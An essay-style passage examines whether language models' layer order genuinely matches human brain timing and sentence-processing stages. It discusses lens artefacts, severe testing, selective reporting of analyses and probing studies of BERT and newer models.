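The statistics of language may explain some apparent predictions by the brain. Brain activity before a word begins carries information about that word, which looks like anticipation. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses evidence that this could arise because neighbouring words are related, so the response to one word carries information about the next.

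All this helps to explain why models match the brain at all, but not yet why deeper layers match later activity. To explain that, sceptics need some difference in timing in the brain, though a very simple one might be enough.

### Two brain responses can look like a sequence

Imagine a brain that does only two things with a word. It responds to the word's form at around 100 milliseconds and to its context at around 300. Imagine also a network whose layers gradually trade information about form for information about context. If $d$ is a layer's depth, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, suppose that the share of brain activity it explains at time $t$ (in milliseconds) is

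$$f_d(t) = (1-d)\,e^{-(t-100)^2/200^2} + d\,e^{-(t-300)^2/200^2}$$

The first term is the response to form, and the second is the response to context. The 200 in the denominators sets how long each response lasts. The table shows when five evenly spaced layers match this brain best, and what happens if the responses last half as long.

| Depth $d$ | Best match, width 200 | Best match, width 100 |
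|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 0.25 | 128 ms | 101 ms |
| 0.5 | 200 ms | 104 and 296 ms (tied) |
| 0.75 | 272 ms | 299 ms |
| 1 | 300 ms | 300 ms |

With the wide responses, the correlation between depth and peak time is 0.99. Each layer peaks later than the one before, and the middle layer peaks at 200 milliseconds, although neither of this brain's two responses peaks then. The responses overlap so much that their sum has a single peak, which moves from one response's peak time to the other's as the weights change. With the narrow responses, the peaks cluster around two times, but the correlation is still 0.87, whichever of the tied peaks one uses.

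This weakens the inference from the podcast study that there were more than two steps. Layers 5, 25 and 45 of GPT-2 XL peaked one after another in the inferior frontal gyrus, but two overlapping responses would produce the same pattern. Goldstein and colleagues also averaged the brain signal over a sliding 200-millisecond window before fitting their encoding models, which widens any brief response.

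Their control with interpolated layers answers part of this. The artificial layers, mixtures of the first and last, are a network of this kind, and the real layers followed the brain's timing more closely. So the two kinds of information can't simply be those found in GPT-2 XL's first and last layers, traded off evenly. But context could build up in the middle layers and partly fade before the output. Those middle layers would not lie on a straight line between the first and last, so such a network could pass the control even if the brain had only two responses. This is a realistic possibility because middle layers fit the brain best.

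A more direct test can distinguish two brain responses from a longer sequence. If the brain has only two responses, every layer's curve is a weighted sum of the same two curves. The podcast study produced a grid of brain scores for each electrode, with 48 layers and 161 lags, and two responses would give that grid a rank of two, apart from noise. A longer sequence would give it a higher rank. The test requires clean data, because a real sequence of broad, closely spaced responses would produce a grid close to rank two.

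Some of the claim about order still holds in the toy case, because its network and its brain both go from form to context. But the case undermines the inference from a high correlation to a long series of matching stages.

### Orders that come from the lens

Some orders may come from the instrument used to read the model's layers. Both lenses give the model's own output at the last layer, and the tuned lens is trained to approximate that output at every earlier layer. Any network read this way will appear to approach its answer. It will also have a "time to decision", since there is always some layer after which the leading answer stays the same.

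Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, including Ariel Goldstein, the first author of the podcast study, found a more surprising order of this kind in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024). They used the logit lens on GPT-2 XL to record the layer from which each place in the model's ranking of next tokens no longer changed. First place tended to settle first, then second, then third. They measured this tendency with a strict version of Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and counts ties as failures. The average was 0.187 in the trained model. In a GPT-2 XL with random weights it was 0.082, still significantly above what they got by shuffling the layers.

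A random network also settles its top-ranked word before its second, and nobody would describe this as deciding on one word and then considering another. Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute the order to the transformer architecture, and propose that the network switches from one task to the next as each place in the ranking is settled. In trained models, they triggered the switch by transplanting activity from a position where first place had already settled.

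Simple arithmetic might explain the order, however. Among thousands of random scores, the gap between the highest and the second-highest is typically about twice the gap between the second and the third, and three times the gap between the third and the fourth. If each layer changes all the scores slightly, tokens with close scores swap places most often, so lower places settle later. The transplant fits this account too, because activity in which one token is already well ahead should keep that token ahead.

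An order can therefore appear without any learning. But the trained model's tau was more than twice the random model's, so architecture and method don't obviously account for the whole effect. Studies that relate lens readings to human data can also test whether the link depends on layer order and training. Riccio and Maturo found that, for most words, the tuned lens completed 90% of the total change in its reading only in the top fifth of the network, as one would expect if the lens itself shaped the course of the readings. Even so, the link they found with reading times disappeared when they shuffled the layers or used untrained networks, although they could test untrained networks only with the logit lens.

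The lens argument is also limited because it can explain why a reading ends at the model's final answer, but not which answers the model favours in earlier layers. In OLMo-2 13B, Chicago led in the middle layers and Springfield at the end. A lens that only drew every reading towards the output would have favoured Springfield throughout. The argument does not apply directly to encoding models either, because they use a layer's activity without passing it through the output step.

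### From a match to a mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the inference itself. They think much of the literature on networks and brains reasons as follows: if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; therefore, it does what humans do. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is false. Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. But that premise and a correlation don't prove that the model does what humans do. Concluding that they do is affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

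Guest and Martin argue that researchers don't really believe the false premise either. Tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, can make a vision network classify it as a gibbon, so the network plainly does not see as people do. Anyone who accepted the premise would have to conclude that the network can't correlate with human data, but researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting.

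Proponents of this view argue that different mechanisms can do the same job. Two clocks with identical faces can show the same time even if one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. You can't learn how one works by reading the time on the other.

Defenders of a shared computation could object that the clock example compares only the faces, while they use model layers and brain recordings to compare internal processing. But the two clocks also share an order internally. The cogs in one and the chip in the other both add up seconds into minutes before adding up minutes into hours, because keeping time requires that order.

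On its own, the charge of fallacy is weaker than it seems. Most scientific evidence affirms the consequent in this sense, because scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis, observe the predicted result and become more confident in the hypothesis. Guest and Martin say that they don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. A match can therefore support a shared computation without proving it. How much support it gives depends on how likely the match would be without a shared computation, which the other three arguments address. In the earlier illustration, that likelihood was 0.6, and the match raised the probability of a shared computation from 50% to 60%. If those arguments justified raising 0.6 to 0.85, the same match would raise the probability only to 51%.

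### What the sceptics still have to explain

One reply to the sceptics is that people and models still share an order even if the task forces it on both. Flight requires wings of certain shapes, and we still learn something about both birds and bats when we find that their wings have those shapes. Likewise, if every competent listener has to identify words before phrases, people and models have that in common, and the constraint explains why.

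Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. A model that shares no mechanism with people can still provide the first kind, by showing that something people thought necessary isn't. The transformers in the MEG study, for example, have no signals running from later layers back to earlier ones as they process a word, so a brain-like order doesn't require such loops. For the second kind, Suzuki and Sugawara want a model that takes the same type of input as people, broadly predicts their behaviour, and has internal steps that correspond to those in the brain. They conclude that current language models don't meet these conditions.

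The sceptics also have to explain why Raugel and colleagues found no temporal alignment in untrained networks, and more of it with larger models and longer contexts. These results are a problem for the view that architecture or regression creates the order by itself, but much less of a problem for the argument from parts and wholes, which applies only to competent systems. An untrained network doesn't combine words into phrases, and neither can a model that sees only one word at a time. The growth with size also levels off. Llama 3.3 70B did not do much better than Llama 3.2 3B, as one might expect if the order comes with competence and the smaller model is already competent enough.

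Competence doesn't fully explain the shared order, though. If it produces the order, models that predict words better should follow the brain's timing more closely. Raugel and colleagues found no significant link between word prediction and the match to the brain's timing across model sizes, although they compared only a few models.

BERT and RoBERTa are a bigger problem for this view. They are competent, they learned from human language, and they have to build wholes from parts. They match brain activity about as well as other models do, yet their layers follow its timing much less closely. Sceptics can answer that these models see the end of a sentence while processing its beginning, which changes what they can build and when. The order would then be forced only on systems that take in words one at a time, as listeners do. That is a sensible answer, but the more conditions a system has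 to meet before the order is forced on it, the more we can infer about the system from a match. A model that follows the brain's timing closely would probably be trained, reasonably large, supplied with context and restricted to the words so far. These properties don't amount to a shared mechanism, but they are more than we could infer if any language system would show the same order.

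## The view that resemblance counts only when the test could have failed

Raugel and colleagues' method could show a model failing to follow the brain's timing, and it did so for BERT, RoBERTa and the untrained networks. Some philosophers and psychologists think this matters more than any match. In their view, a match is evidence of resemblance only in proportion to how likely the study was to report a mismatch if there was no resemblance. They can hold this view without deciding whether models and brains share a computation, because the standard applies to the evidence for either answer.

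### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) expects everyone to accept at least that agreement with a claim is bad evidence if the method was almost certain to find agreement and could hardly have revealed a flaw in the claim. Mayo (2024) also says that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed, "just if it is". Those last words rule out tests that fail everything, so a good test must make a mismatch likely if the claim is false and unlikely if it is true.

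The severity of a test is roughly one minus the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match without a shared computation. If that probability is 60%, the severity is about 0.4, and if it is one in six, the severity is about 0.83.

Mayo's favourite example of a test without severity is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes match the target, but the match has nothing to do with his aim. She also retells a case from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The chemist Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were all roots of carbon's atomic weight, and he found similar formulas for other elements, adjusting the formula in half of the cases. Peirce paired the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that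 any agreement had to be accidental, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. Riccio and Maturo's analysis with the layers in random order works on the same principle, but in their case the link disappeared.

A severe test can also give strong positive evidence. Mayo describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of four or five pounds, and all correctly register the extra weight when she holds three one-pound books. Scales that weigh the books correctly are unlikely to all be wrong about her. Researchers could check a tool for reading processing order in the same way, by running it on networks whose order they already know. Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language would suit this, since its hidden symbols are known. A tool that recovers the right order there, and a different order from a network built to work differently, deserves more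 trust when applied to GPT-2 XL.

A study can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Raugel and colleagues included an untrained baseline, which severely tested the claim that temporal alignment needs a trained network. They did not severely test the claim that the model and the brain go through a long series of matching stages, because two overlapping brain responses would probably have produced a high correlation too.

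### Networks that see and networks that remember

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has done the most to apply this standard to comparisons between networks and people. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard matters especially for deep networks, which have so many adjustable parameters that they may solve a task in several different ways. A network's agreement with people on the task doesn't show which of these ways the network uses.

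*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) describes an example in which people and a network learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, though nobody tells them this. Both sort new objects correctly as long as the arrangement stays the same. The researchers then keep the parts but change the arrangement, for instance by moving the upper part below the lower one. People change their answer, but the network doesn't, because it had learned to recognise the parts. A researcher who stopped before the rearrangement would have reported that networks categorise objects as people do.

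Bowers gives a more recent example in a comment under Mayo's post. Centaur, a language model that its developers presented as a model of human cognition, predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. The developers tested it on held-out data and did not manipulate anything to test a hypothesis. When Bowers and colleagues changed the material, they found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory task where people manage about seven. It would also answer correctly with a reaction time of one millisecond if asked to. *Nature*, which had published Centaur, rejected their commentary, saying that nobody should expect the model to match people "in extreme situations". Bowers replies that a limited short-term memory is not an extreme thing to expect from a model of human short-term memory.

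Two of the examples in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), a reply to critics by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, bear on processing order and brain scores. The first is work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who compared vision networks with higher-quality brain recordings. The correspondence between the levels of the network and the levels of the visual cortex, which had started this line of research, disappeared for familiar objects. The second is a 2021 study of language by Schrimpf and colleagues, in which the best models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. The explainable part was only 4% to 10% of the total in three of the four datasets, and the models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than inside them. If the claim is that a model processes language as the brain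 does, the match should fail in areas that don't process language.

Many vision researchers disagree with this emphasis. Bowers and colleagues quote Love and Mok, who see little point in falsifying models that everyone already knows to be wrong and incomplete, and would rather use the data to choose among the available models. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, regard deep networks as a language for stating many different hypotheses about computation. One network's failure then counts against one hypothesis, not the whole approach. That seems right, and it is compatible with severe testing, since each network can face its own test. But if researchers respond to every failure by trying another network, and stop at the first one that matches, they were close to guaranteed to find a match.

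### Looking where the answer is yes

People tend to test their ideas on cases where they expect the idea to hold. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic demonstration. Subjects heard that 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and had to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Most thought of something like "increasing by two" and proposed triples such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, and they grew confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 subjects found it without first announcing a wrong one.

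Psychologists often call this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think the term runs together two different things. They call the habit of checking cases where one expects a yes the positive test strategy, and show that it is often the best way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose a property occurs in a fraction $p$ of all cases, and a hypothesis predicts it in the same fraction of cases, though not always the right ones. False alarms and misses are then equally numerous, but the false alarms lie within the small set of predicted cases, so they are easier to find:

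$$\frac{P(\text{error found}\mid\text{positive test})}{P(\text{error found}\mid\text{negative test})}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a property that occurs in 10% of cases, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to expose an error. Positive testing fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the guess "increasing by two" also fits the true rule, so no positive test can show that the guess is wrong.

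Research on processing order may be in the same position. The narrow hypothesis is that systems that share the brain's computation show the human order. The sceptics' wider rule is that any competent system that has to build wholes from parts shows it. The wider rule covers every case the narrow hypothesis covers, so another trained language model with a human-like order fits both. The useful cases are those the narrow hypothesis doesn't cover, such as Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer, which favours the wider rule, and BERT, which counts against it.

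Klayman and Ha also describe a simple change that helped people a great deal with Wason's task. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told subjects that every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying that it did or didn't fit the rule. Subjects proposed even fewer triples that they expected to break their rule, but they now had two rules to find and looked for examples of each. Interpretability researchers could similarly write down what a non-human account of their model predicts and look for that as well.

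### How a familiar story gets easier to find

Even an honest researcher can make a study of a model's layers hard to fail, for example by choosing the human theory after seeing the results. Psychology offers many accounts of how people process language, so a researcher who finds an order in a model can usually find a theory that includes the same order.

Names can similarly affect how researchers interpret results. Once they call a group of layers "syntactic" or "sensory", they tend to read later results in that light, whether or not anyone has tested what else the name implies. With probes, the naming starts even earlier, because researchers have to label the training data. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where what a probe finds depends heavily on whether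 researchers label the squares by colour or by whose turn it is. They raise the same worry about probes for truth, since a probe trained on true and false sentences might equally be tracking what experts widely believe. A probe for grammatical roles could likewise be tracking word position, even though the plot of its accuracy would be labelled "grammar".

Choosing the best-fitting layer also gives a study more flexibility to find a resemblance. Some layer always fits best, even when the differences are noise, and with 48 layers there is a good chance that its position will fit a theory. Researchers also decide when to stop checking. They recheck the lens, the labels and the code after a strange result, but may publish a result that looks like a textbook diagram of the human mind without rechecking it. Errors that produce familiar results are therefore missed more often than errors that produce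 strange ones.

The arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Three stages can occur in six orders. If a model's order had nothing to do with the human one and all six were equally likely, it would match one time in six. (This is also how often three different numbers picked at random come out in increasing order, so Wason's rule was narrower than it looks.) With $n$ independent analyses and $m$ orders that would count as human, the chance of at least one match is

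$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{6}\right)^n$$

| Analyses | One human order counts | Either of two counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% |
| 10 | 84% | 98% |

Five analyses is not many, since two lenses, two sets of sentences and two ways of defining where a curve peaks already give eight. Such analyses usually share a model and some data, so they tend to agree. This makes the true chance of a match lower than the table's figures, though never lower than the chance for a single analysis. However, the assumption that all orders are equally likely favors the researchers by making an accidental match look less likely. If any system has to identify words before it can process grammar or meaning, only two orders remain. A match then has a chance of one in two, and five independent analyses find at least one 97% of the time. A longer order, fixed in advance, is much harder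 to match by accident. Five stages can occur in 120 orders, and five independent analyses would match a given one only 4% of the time, as long as the task itself doesn't rule out most of the others.

In the earlier illustration, a match with a one-in-six chance of occurring by accident had a likelihood ratio of 5.4 and raised even odds to 84%. That assumed a single analysis. Suppose a team runs five and reports only that one of them matched. A shared computation would almost certainly produce at least one match in five, but accident would produce one about 60% of the time. The ratio is therefore about 1/0.60, or 1.7, and belief rises to only 63%. If either of two human orders would also have counted as a match, belief rises to only 54%.

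The picture changes completely if the team reports all five results and four were mismatches. With a 0.9 chance of a match in each analysis if the computation is shared, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{5\times 0.9\times 0.1^4}{5\times\frac{1}{6}\times\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^4}\approx\frac{1}{900}$$

Taken together, the five analyses are overwhelming evidence against a shared computation, although they looked mildly favourable when only one was reported. Real analyses are not independent, so the true figure would be less extreme, but it would still be evidence against one.

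Statisticians disagree about whether the strength of evidence depends on the rule researchers used to decide when to stop. Mayo (2025) objects to tests based on Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used as a measure of evidence, because they ignore this rule. In the example, the ratio is 1/900 whether the team planned five analyses or meant to go on until something matched. Mayo thinks the plan matters, since a team that goes on until it finds a match is bound to find one. A Bayesian can answer that the four mismatches already weaken the case for resemblance. The dispute is less pressing for research on processing order, because both sides need to know about the mismatches, which papers often leave out.

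### Which human order?

A fixed standard would remove some of this freedom, but psychologists don't agree on the order in which people process a sentence. In a model that the neuroscientist Angela Friederici set out in 2002, processing starts with grammar. Between about 100 and 300 milliseconds after a word begins, the listener uses its category (noun, verb, preposition) to build the structure of the phrase. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the listener processes meaning and works out who did what to whom. Later, the listener combines the results and repairs any conflict.

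Some of the evidence comes from German sentences with deliberate errors. "The volcano was eaten" produces an N400, the brain response linked to meaning. "The ice cream was in-the eaten", which is missing a noun, produces an earlier response. When Anja Hahne and Friederici combined the two errors in one sentence, the N400 did not appear, which suggested that the brain doesn't try to fit a word's meaning into a sentence whose structure is already wrong. Karsten Steinhauer and John Drury argued in 2012 that the early response may be partly an artefact, because the words just before the error also differ between the sentences being compared.

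In 1994, Maryellen MacDonald, Neal Pearlmutter and Mark Seidenberg proposed that people instead use every available cue at once, including grammar, meaning, plausibility and how often a verb appears in a given construction, and that the cues compete until one reading wins. Take "The defendant examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable." Readers tend to assume that the defendant did the examining, and they slow down at "by the lawyer". John Trueswell and colleagues found much less slowing when the sentence began with "The evidence", which can't examine anything. This suggests that meaning influenced the grammatical analysis from the start. Defenders of a grammar-first account can reply that readers still build the wrong structure first but abandon it sooner. David Townsend and Thomas Bever have proposed nearly the reverse of Friederici's order, in which listeners reach a rough meaning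 from familiar patterns and work out the full grammar afterwards.

A language model could therefore match some theory of human language processing whatever order it showed. If grammar becomes readable before meaning, the result fits Friederici's theory. If the two rise together across the layers, it fits that of MacDonald and her colleagues, and if meaning comes first, it fits Townsend and Bever's. All three results could be called human-like, but at most one of them resembles what people do. This is a particular problem for studies that compare a model's layers with the traditional sequence from linguistics, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT. Studies that compare the model directly with people's brain recordings or reading times avoid the problem, at least until someone explains the match by assigning a processing stage to each layer.

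### Human assumptions in both directions

There is some evidence that human comparisons shape the whole field and not only a few studies. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that terms attributing human traits to language models are widespread and becoming more common. They identify five assumptions behind this language, including that models have to reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are a good way to evaluate models. A count of words can't show that any particular finding is wrong, and "attention" in a paper on transformers is mostly the name of a component. But the count makes it more plausible that researchers look first for a human-like explanation, and when they do, the choices described above are all biased in the same direction.

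The opposite mistake is to assume that a model which solves a problem differently from people hasn't really solved it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against this in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* and call it mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a model with a general method for addition can add, however strange the method looks, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on new numbers. Neel Nanda and colleagues found one such strange but general method in a small transformer, which had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, by turning numbers into rotations around a circle.

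A mismatch with humans therefore need not be a fault in the model or in an interpretation of it. Centaur's memory for 256 digits is a serious problem if Centaur is supposed to model human memory, but it doesn't suggest that Centaur's memory is poor. Similarly, a model that works out meaning before grammar may understand sentences well, and an interpretation that reports this odd order may be correct.

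Millière and Rathkopf add that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Too little computation can also make a model fail. Huginn, the model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", but after more it settled on the correct "glow sticks". Anyone who looked only at the early repetitions would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

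Proponents of severe testing have to take this seriously, because a test that shows mismatches for irrelevant reasons fails Mayo's own condition, "just if it is". A lens that can't decode a model's early layers may show a non-human order even when the model has a human one. Millière and Rathkopf suggest starting with human abilities as a template and revising it as researchers learn how the model works. They expect studies of a model's internals to help with this, but not automatically, since researchers can often decode a feature that contributes little to what the model does.

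## Does the order survive a change of test material?

One way to test a claim about processing order is to rerun the analysis on different sentences. If the order is a property of the model, it should stay much the same. Several teams have run this test, or something close to it, on the best-known claim of this kind, which *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) made about BERT.

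Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight language tasks and summarised the order in which information became available: parts of speech first, then parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), named entities (people, places and organisations), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language software performs these tasks in the same order.

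### An engineer's order

Engineers used to build language software as a chain of separate programs, called a pipeline. One program labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later programs used the parse. The programs ran in that order because each needed the output of earlier ones. Tenney and colleagues compared BERT with this pipeline, not with reading times or brain recordings.

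The pipeline does have a link to psychology, though. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) trace its history in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* The pioneers of machine translation tried to carry unresolved ambiguities from one step to the next. Strict stages became common only around 1980, partly because psychologists such as Merrill Garrett and Jerry Fodor were arguing that the mind processes language in separate modules. Other psychologists soon described human processing as "highly flexible", but the association persisted, and a network that resembles the pipeline can easily seem to process language as a person does. Niu and colleagues object to such "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth".

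Recent work still compares models with people. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found that grammar and meaning are partly separate inside current models. They suggest that, if further studies agree, the independence of grammar could be a universal property that emerges in both human minds and language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, is more cautious and does not accept evidence from inside a model as proof of a "human-like cognitive architecture".

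### The expected layer

The information for a task may lie in several layers, so Tenney and colleagues gave each probe access to every layer up to a certain depth. If $S_\ell$ is the score of a probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$. For a network with $L$ layers, the expected layer is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta_\ell}$$

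Suppose a probe scores 0.50 with only the input to the network (layer 0), and then 0.70, 0.80 and 0.82 as it gains access to layers 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, so

$$E=\frac{1\times 0.20+2\times 0.10+3\times 0.02}{0.20+0.10+0.02}=\frac{0.46}{0.32}\approx 1.44$$

So the expected layer is the average location of the improvements, and small improvements in deep layers can change it a lot. Niu and colleagues say the measure is really a "layer torque". If this network had 24 layers, like the larger version of BERT, and layer 20 added another 0.02, the expected layer would rise from 1.44 to 2.53, even though the first two layers would still account for almost 90% of the total gain.

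They also point out that all eight tasks had their largest gain within the first four layers, six of them in the first. Tasks such as coreference count as "late" because their smaller gains continue further into the network. A task with equal gains across 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though nothing special would happen in the middle of the network.

Even by this measure, BERT didn't follow the pipeline exactly. Named entities came before dependency parsing, the task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically. Tenney and colleagues leave entities out when they describe the progression in their results.

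### Near words and distant words

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the original findings but disputed the explanation. They suspected that some tasks come late because the words involved are further apart, not because the tasks are about meaning. They call this distance the context length, which is the length of the name for a name and the distance between the two words for a grammatical dependency. They tested the 12-layer version of BERT on seven of the tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. For four of these, including dependency parsing and coreference, the expected layer rose as they allowed longer examples.

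They then grouped the examples into four length ranges. In every range, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than entity recognition. But when they compared only dependencies from the longest range (nine or more) with only names of length three to five, parsing had the higher expected layer.

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which can occur with just two imaginary tasks. Task A comes one layer earlier than task B for both short and long examples, but 90% of A's examples are long and 90% of B's are short.

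| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (90% long) | 3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Task B (90% short) | 4 | 7 | 4.3 |

A now appears to come 1.4 layers later than B. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of long examples in the two tasks, the averages are $3+3a$ and $4+3b$, so A appears later whenever $a-b$ is more than one third. With the same share in both tasks, A comes exactly one layer earlier, whatever that share is. (The real measure also gives more weight to examples on which the probe's score rises more.)

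By choosing a mix of context lengths for each task separately, Slobodkin and colleagues could arrange the seven tasks in 196 different orders. That is about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, so varying the context length does not make the order arbitrary. Some of the 196 orders come from extreme mixes that no ordinary text would contain, but length also mattered with realistic mixes. When the researchers gave pairs of tasks the same mix of lengths, taken from one of the two real datasets, the gap between the tasks changed by as much as 1.24 layers, and some pairs swapped places.

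For parsing and entities, controlling for length supports the pipeline order, because parsing comes first at every length, as it does in traditional software. Slobodkin and colleagues likewise found that phrase labels (such as "noun phrase") came before semantic roles at every length. This pair is closer to the distinction between grammar and meaning, but its order also depended on the choice of examples, because semantic roles came first when the researchers combined long phrases with short-range roles.

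Whether context length undermines the original claim depends on what the claim was. Coreference is hard partly because a pronoun often refers to something in an earlier clause, far away in the text. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore treat length as a mediator, a step through which the task affects the layer, rather than as an unrelated nuisance. If length explains most of the order, the order is still real, but it would run from nearby words to distant ones, and only loosely from grammar to meaning.

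### Other measures, other seeds

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of sentences. Tenney and colleagues also used a measure called the centre of gravity, for which a probe learns how much weight to give each layer and the result is the weighted average layer. Niu and colleagues compared both measures with the pipeline's order, using the same network and sentences. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which is not significant with eight tasks. The measures may answer different questions, since information that appears early may remain useful in later layers, but only the expected layer strongly supports the pipeline.

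Niu and colleagues also re-examined a similar 2019 study of BERT, in which Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah had placed surface information in the bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. The rank correlation between each task's best layer and its level in this scheme was 0.596. It fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, which were recovering a sentence's length and identifying which words it contains. Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, that learns which layers and words to rely on for each sentence. They ran it with 20 random seeds, and the correlation was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. BERT's layers therefore separated surface features from everything else, but hardly separated grammar from meaning.

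The last part of that result is weaker than it looks, because three of the five tasks labelled "semantic" were identifying a sentence's tense, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was. A reviewer objected that these are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If so, there is no reason to expect them to come later than the grammatical tasks. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, performance on the task that most clearly concerns meaning, spotting a word that has been replaced with an unsuitable one, was best at layer 12, the last layer.

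GridLoc's results also varied with the random seed that set the probe's starting point. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the layer the probe relied on most had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The words the probe relied on were much more stable. To identify tense, for example, it used the verb, usually in every layer.

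Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compared two ways of locating a task in a model's layers, by the layer where accuracy is highest and by the layer that improves most on the one before. They used seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. One would expect a model to label a word in its usual role ("run" as a verb, for example) earlier than a word in an unusual one. On average, accuracy did peak earlier for usual roles (layer 3.6) than for unusual ones (6.1), but the largest gain came later for usual roles (layer 2.3) than for unusual ones (1.3).

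Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested a second pair of tasks, finding the word that a given word depends on and finding the word that this second word depends on. The expected order held, at least when measured by the share of the total gain that came from the early layers. The first three layers supplied 67% of the gain for the first task and 61% for the second. Results differed between models, however. Accuracy for words in their usual role peaked at layer 2 in the Turkish model and layer 6 in the German one. The models also differ in their training data, so language may not explain the difference.

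### Newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and today's chatbots use a different kind of model, the decoder, which reads only forwards. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Of the probing studies, 56 reported where grammatical information was strongest, most often in the middle layers. These studies usually found it in the other layers too, but weaker. Graichen and colleagues think a gradual, overlapping change across the layers describes the findings better than a strict pipeline does. They also caution that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently.

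In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to decoders such as Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, a simple probe identified inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth. Accuracy for the dictionary form started between 80% and 100% and fell in deeper layers.

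The early peak for dictionary forms is consistent with words coming first, but the early layers may only be preserving which word is present, before any analysis of it. Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels, one for each word form, and these did almost as well as the probes for dictionary forms. They add that part of the contrast with inflection may come from difficulty, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from. Inflection has no stage of its own in these models, since it is readable from the first layer to the last.

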